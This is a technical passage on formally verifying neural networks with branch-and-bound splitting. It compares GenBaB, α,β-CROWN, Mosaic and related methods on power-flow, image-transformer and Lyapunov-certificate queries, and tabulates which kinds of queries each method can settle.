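One split can improve several operations at once if they share an input. The method also covers functions outside polynomial arithmetic. On a network with four layers of 100 sine activations, it raised the number of verified instances from 4 to 60 out of 100.

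Shi and colleagues also tested GenBaB on ml4acopf. A search for counterexamples found one among the 23 instances. The table shows how many of the other 22 each version proved:

| Method | Proofs |
|---|---|
| No splits | 16 |
| Splits on ReLUs only, older selection rule | 18 |
| Splits on ReLUs only, GenBaB's selection rule | 21 |
| Splits on all nonlinear operations | 22 |

Most of the improvement came from better splits on ReLUs, and splitting the other operations added one proof. ReLU splits also accounted for most of the improvement on image transformers. On one of them, α,β-CROWN verified 1 instance without splits, 47 when it split only ReLUs, and 49 when it split the other operations as well.

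Lyapunov conditions are harder for any method that splits boxes, because their margin shrinks to zero at the target. In the earlier example with V = x1² + x2² and u = −2 · x2, V falls by at least a tenth of its value at every step, so the margin at distance r from the target can be as small as about 0.1 · r². The error of the linear bounds on a box of width w is proportional to w², so the boxes have to shrink in proportion to r. No finite number of boxes can reach the target itself, so the query leaves out a region around it. With two state variables, each halving of that region's radius adds roughly the same number of boxes.

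Published results for such conditions also cover only small networks. According to Teuber and colleagues, related work on infinite-time safety had not gone beyond 30 neurons in similar settings. They suggest using Mosaic to check learned certificates of this kind, but have not tested this use.

### Which methods can settle every query

Suppose the inputs form a box and the property requires F ≤ c, where F is a polynomial in the inputs and outputs of a ReLU network. If the largest value of F is below c, enough splits will prove the property. If it is above c, F exceeds c on a neighbourhood, and testing more and more points will eventually find a counterexample. If it is exactly c, the property is true, but a method that only reduces its error may run forever.

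| Method | Networks | Polynomial properties | Queries it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes with splits | those the linear verifier accepts | any, on bounded ranges | proofs with a margin, and counterexamples by testing |
| Sawtooth layers | ReLU | any, on bounded ranges | proofs with a margin larger than the approximation error |
| GenBaB | any built from supported operations | any, on bounded ranges | proofs with a margin, while a separate search looks for counterexamples |
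| PEREGRiNN | ReLU | those with convex constraints in the query | all, up to numerical tolerance |
| Mosaic | piecewise linear | any, on bounded ranges | all |

The bound y² ≤ 2 on the unit disc is a borderline case, and of these methods only Mosaic can prove it exactly. For a controller with a safety margin, exactness matters less than how many inputs and ReLUs a method can handle. Mosaic's largest network here has 512 ReLUs, and its final step can take doubly exponential time in the number of inputs. GenBaB avoids that step, so it can check image networks with thousands of inputs, but if it times out, the property remains undecided.
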